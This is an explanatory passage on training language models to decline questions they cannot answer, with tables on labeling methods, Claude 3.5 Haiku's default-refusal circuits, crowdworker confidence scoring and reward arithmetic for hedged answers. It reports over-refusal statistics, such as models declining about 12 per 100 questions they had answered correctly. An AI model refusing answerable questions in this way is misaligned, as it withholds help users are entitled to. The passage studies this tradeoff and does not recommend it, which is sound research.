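| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Right answers lost to refusals, per 100 questions | Wrong answers replaced by refusals, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 9 | At most 9 |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 7 | At most 13 |
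| Confidence-Verb | 58.9% | 10.7% | 8 | At most 15 |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 12 | At most 18 |

The instruction alone worked poorly, since the model lost about as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones. Training improved this ratio, but even Multisample lost about 12 right answers while avoiding at most 18 wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a refusal earns 0, those refusals raise the score only if each wrong answer subtracts at least about two thirds of a point.

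Differences between the labeling methods help explain the results. If a model gets a question right in six of ten attempts, Multisample trains it on six right answers and four refusals. A model that learned these proportions exactly and always gave its most likely response would answer when its chance of being right was above roughly 0.5. Under Absolute, the threshold is about 0.1, because one right answer in ten is enough to avoid the "I don't know" label. Each labeling rule implies a penalty for errors, even if nobody states one. In the first section's terms, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point per error, and a threshold of 0.1 to a penalty of about 0.11.

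On clear questions from Natural Questions, Multisample declined 24.4% of those the original model had answered correctly, compared with 15.9% on clear questions from TriviaQA. Absolute declined 9.8%, almost the same as on TriviaQA.

Yang and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have known, and had the model generate 1,000 questions that it could answer.

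| Method | Declined unknown questions | Declined known questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction only | 28.9% | 1.5% |
| Absolute | 34.2% | 8.0% |
| Confidence-Verb | 79.9% | 3.6% |
| Multisample | 86.2% | 9.4% |

Confidence-Verb declined far more of the unknown questions than Absolute did and fewer of the known ones, so better labels can reduce both errors and over-refusal. Its training examples distinguished questions the model usually got right from those it got right only occasionally, while Absolute's did not.

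Ordinary fine-tuning used the true answers to all the training questions, including about a quarter whose answers the model could hardly have known. Afterward, the model never declined a question about the 2023 papers, and its accuracy on the known questions fell from 100% to 87.7%. These results fit Schulman's argument about demonstrations that exceed a model's knowledge, although interference with stored facts could also have lowered accuracy.

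Declining unknown questions had little effect on helpfulness in other tasks. On requests such as summaries and creative writing, GPT-4 rated the original model's helpfulness at 8.62 out of 10, compared with 8.61 for Confidence-Verb and 8.56 for Multisample. The drawback was therefore mainly on factual questions, where the new models would sometimes decline a question that the original model had answered correctly.

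### Claude's default refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for the source of such refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, by tracing how its internal features influence one another. As IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* explains, they found that the model declines unfamiliar questions by default. When it recognizes a name, "known entity" circuits suppress the refusal and it answers.

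The name Marlow Creek would probably not activate those circuits, so the model would answer "I don't know" to a question about the town. If the question were when a small branch library in Chicago opened, the city's name might be enough to suppress the refusal, even if the model had never learned the date. IBM notes that the suppression sometimes happens when it shouldn't.

If a model declines unless something suppresses the refusal, training doesn't have to teach it to detect every missing fact. Training only has to keep a familiar name from suppressing the refusal when the model lacks the fact requested. But if the default refusal is too hard to suppress, the model would also decline questions it could answer about familiar people or places.

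The finding shows that a commercial assistant can learn to decline unfamiliar questions, and that its annotators' instructions, whatever they were, didn't prevent this. It doesn't identify which demonstrations, ratings or rewards produced this default.

### Asking how confident an answer sounds

A refusal is often a blunt response to partial knowledge, and some newer work asks annotators to judge degrees of doubt. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers score how confident an answer sounds, from 0 to 100. These workers judged the answer's wording, whereas those in Shah and Zhou's experiment reported their own confidence.

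Four chatbots supplied the answers, which ranged from confident to completely uncertain. Each worker scored 100 answers along with five that experts had already scored. If the worker's scores for those five differed greatly from the experts', such as 99 for "I guess the answer is ...", the researchers rejected the whole batch.

The instructions told workers to score refusals as 0, but some gave 100 to "I am sorry, but I can't definitively answer that." They may have been rating how sure the model seemed that it couldn't answer. After filtering out unreliable scores, the researchers kept 12,762 of 50,000. Annotators can produce contradictory labels even with an explicit rule about abstention if they misunderstand what they are scoring.

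Tao and colleagues used the data to build a small model that turns an answer's wording into a confidence score. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same task. They then used it to measure how well the confidence expressed in several chatbots' wording matched their accuracy on SimpleQA.

| Model | Calibration error, ordinary prompt | Calibration error, told to hedge when unsure |
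|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Instructing these three models to hedge helped two of them substantially, but all three still had large errors. These figures exclude refusals. The researchers also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on hedged answers, which improved its calibration and made its wording a better guide to which of its answers were right.

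Because the scoring model is fast and takes little compute, Tao and colleagues suggest that developers could use it during training. For example, it could supply the confidence $q$ in the RLCR reward, so that a chatbot would earn more for hedging accurately in ordinary words. The average reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right would again be $2pq - q^2$. The table assumes a 30% chance that the chatbot is right about the library, and its confidence scores are invented.

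| Reply | Confidence score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1911." | 0.95 | −0.33 |
| "I think it opened in 1911." | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| "I'm really not sure, but possibly 1911." | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| "I don't know when it opened." | 0 | 0.00 |

The plain statement would score lower than "I don't know" whenever its chance of being right was below 47.5%. As with numerical confidence, an accurately hedged guess would still score slightly higher than a refusal.
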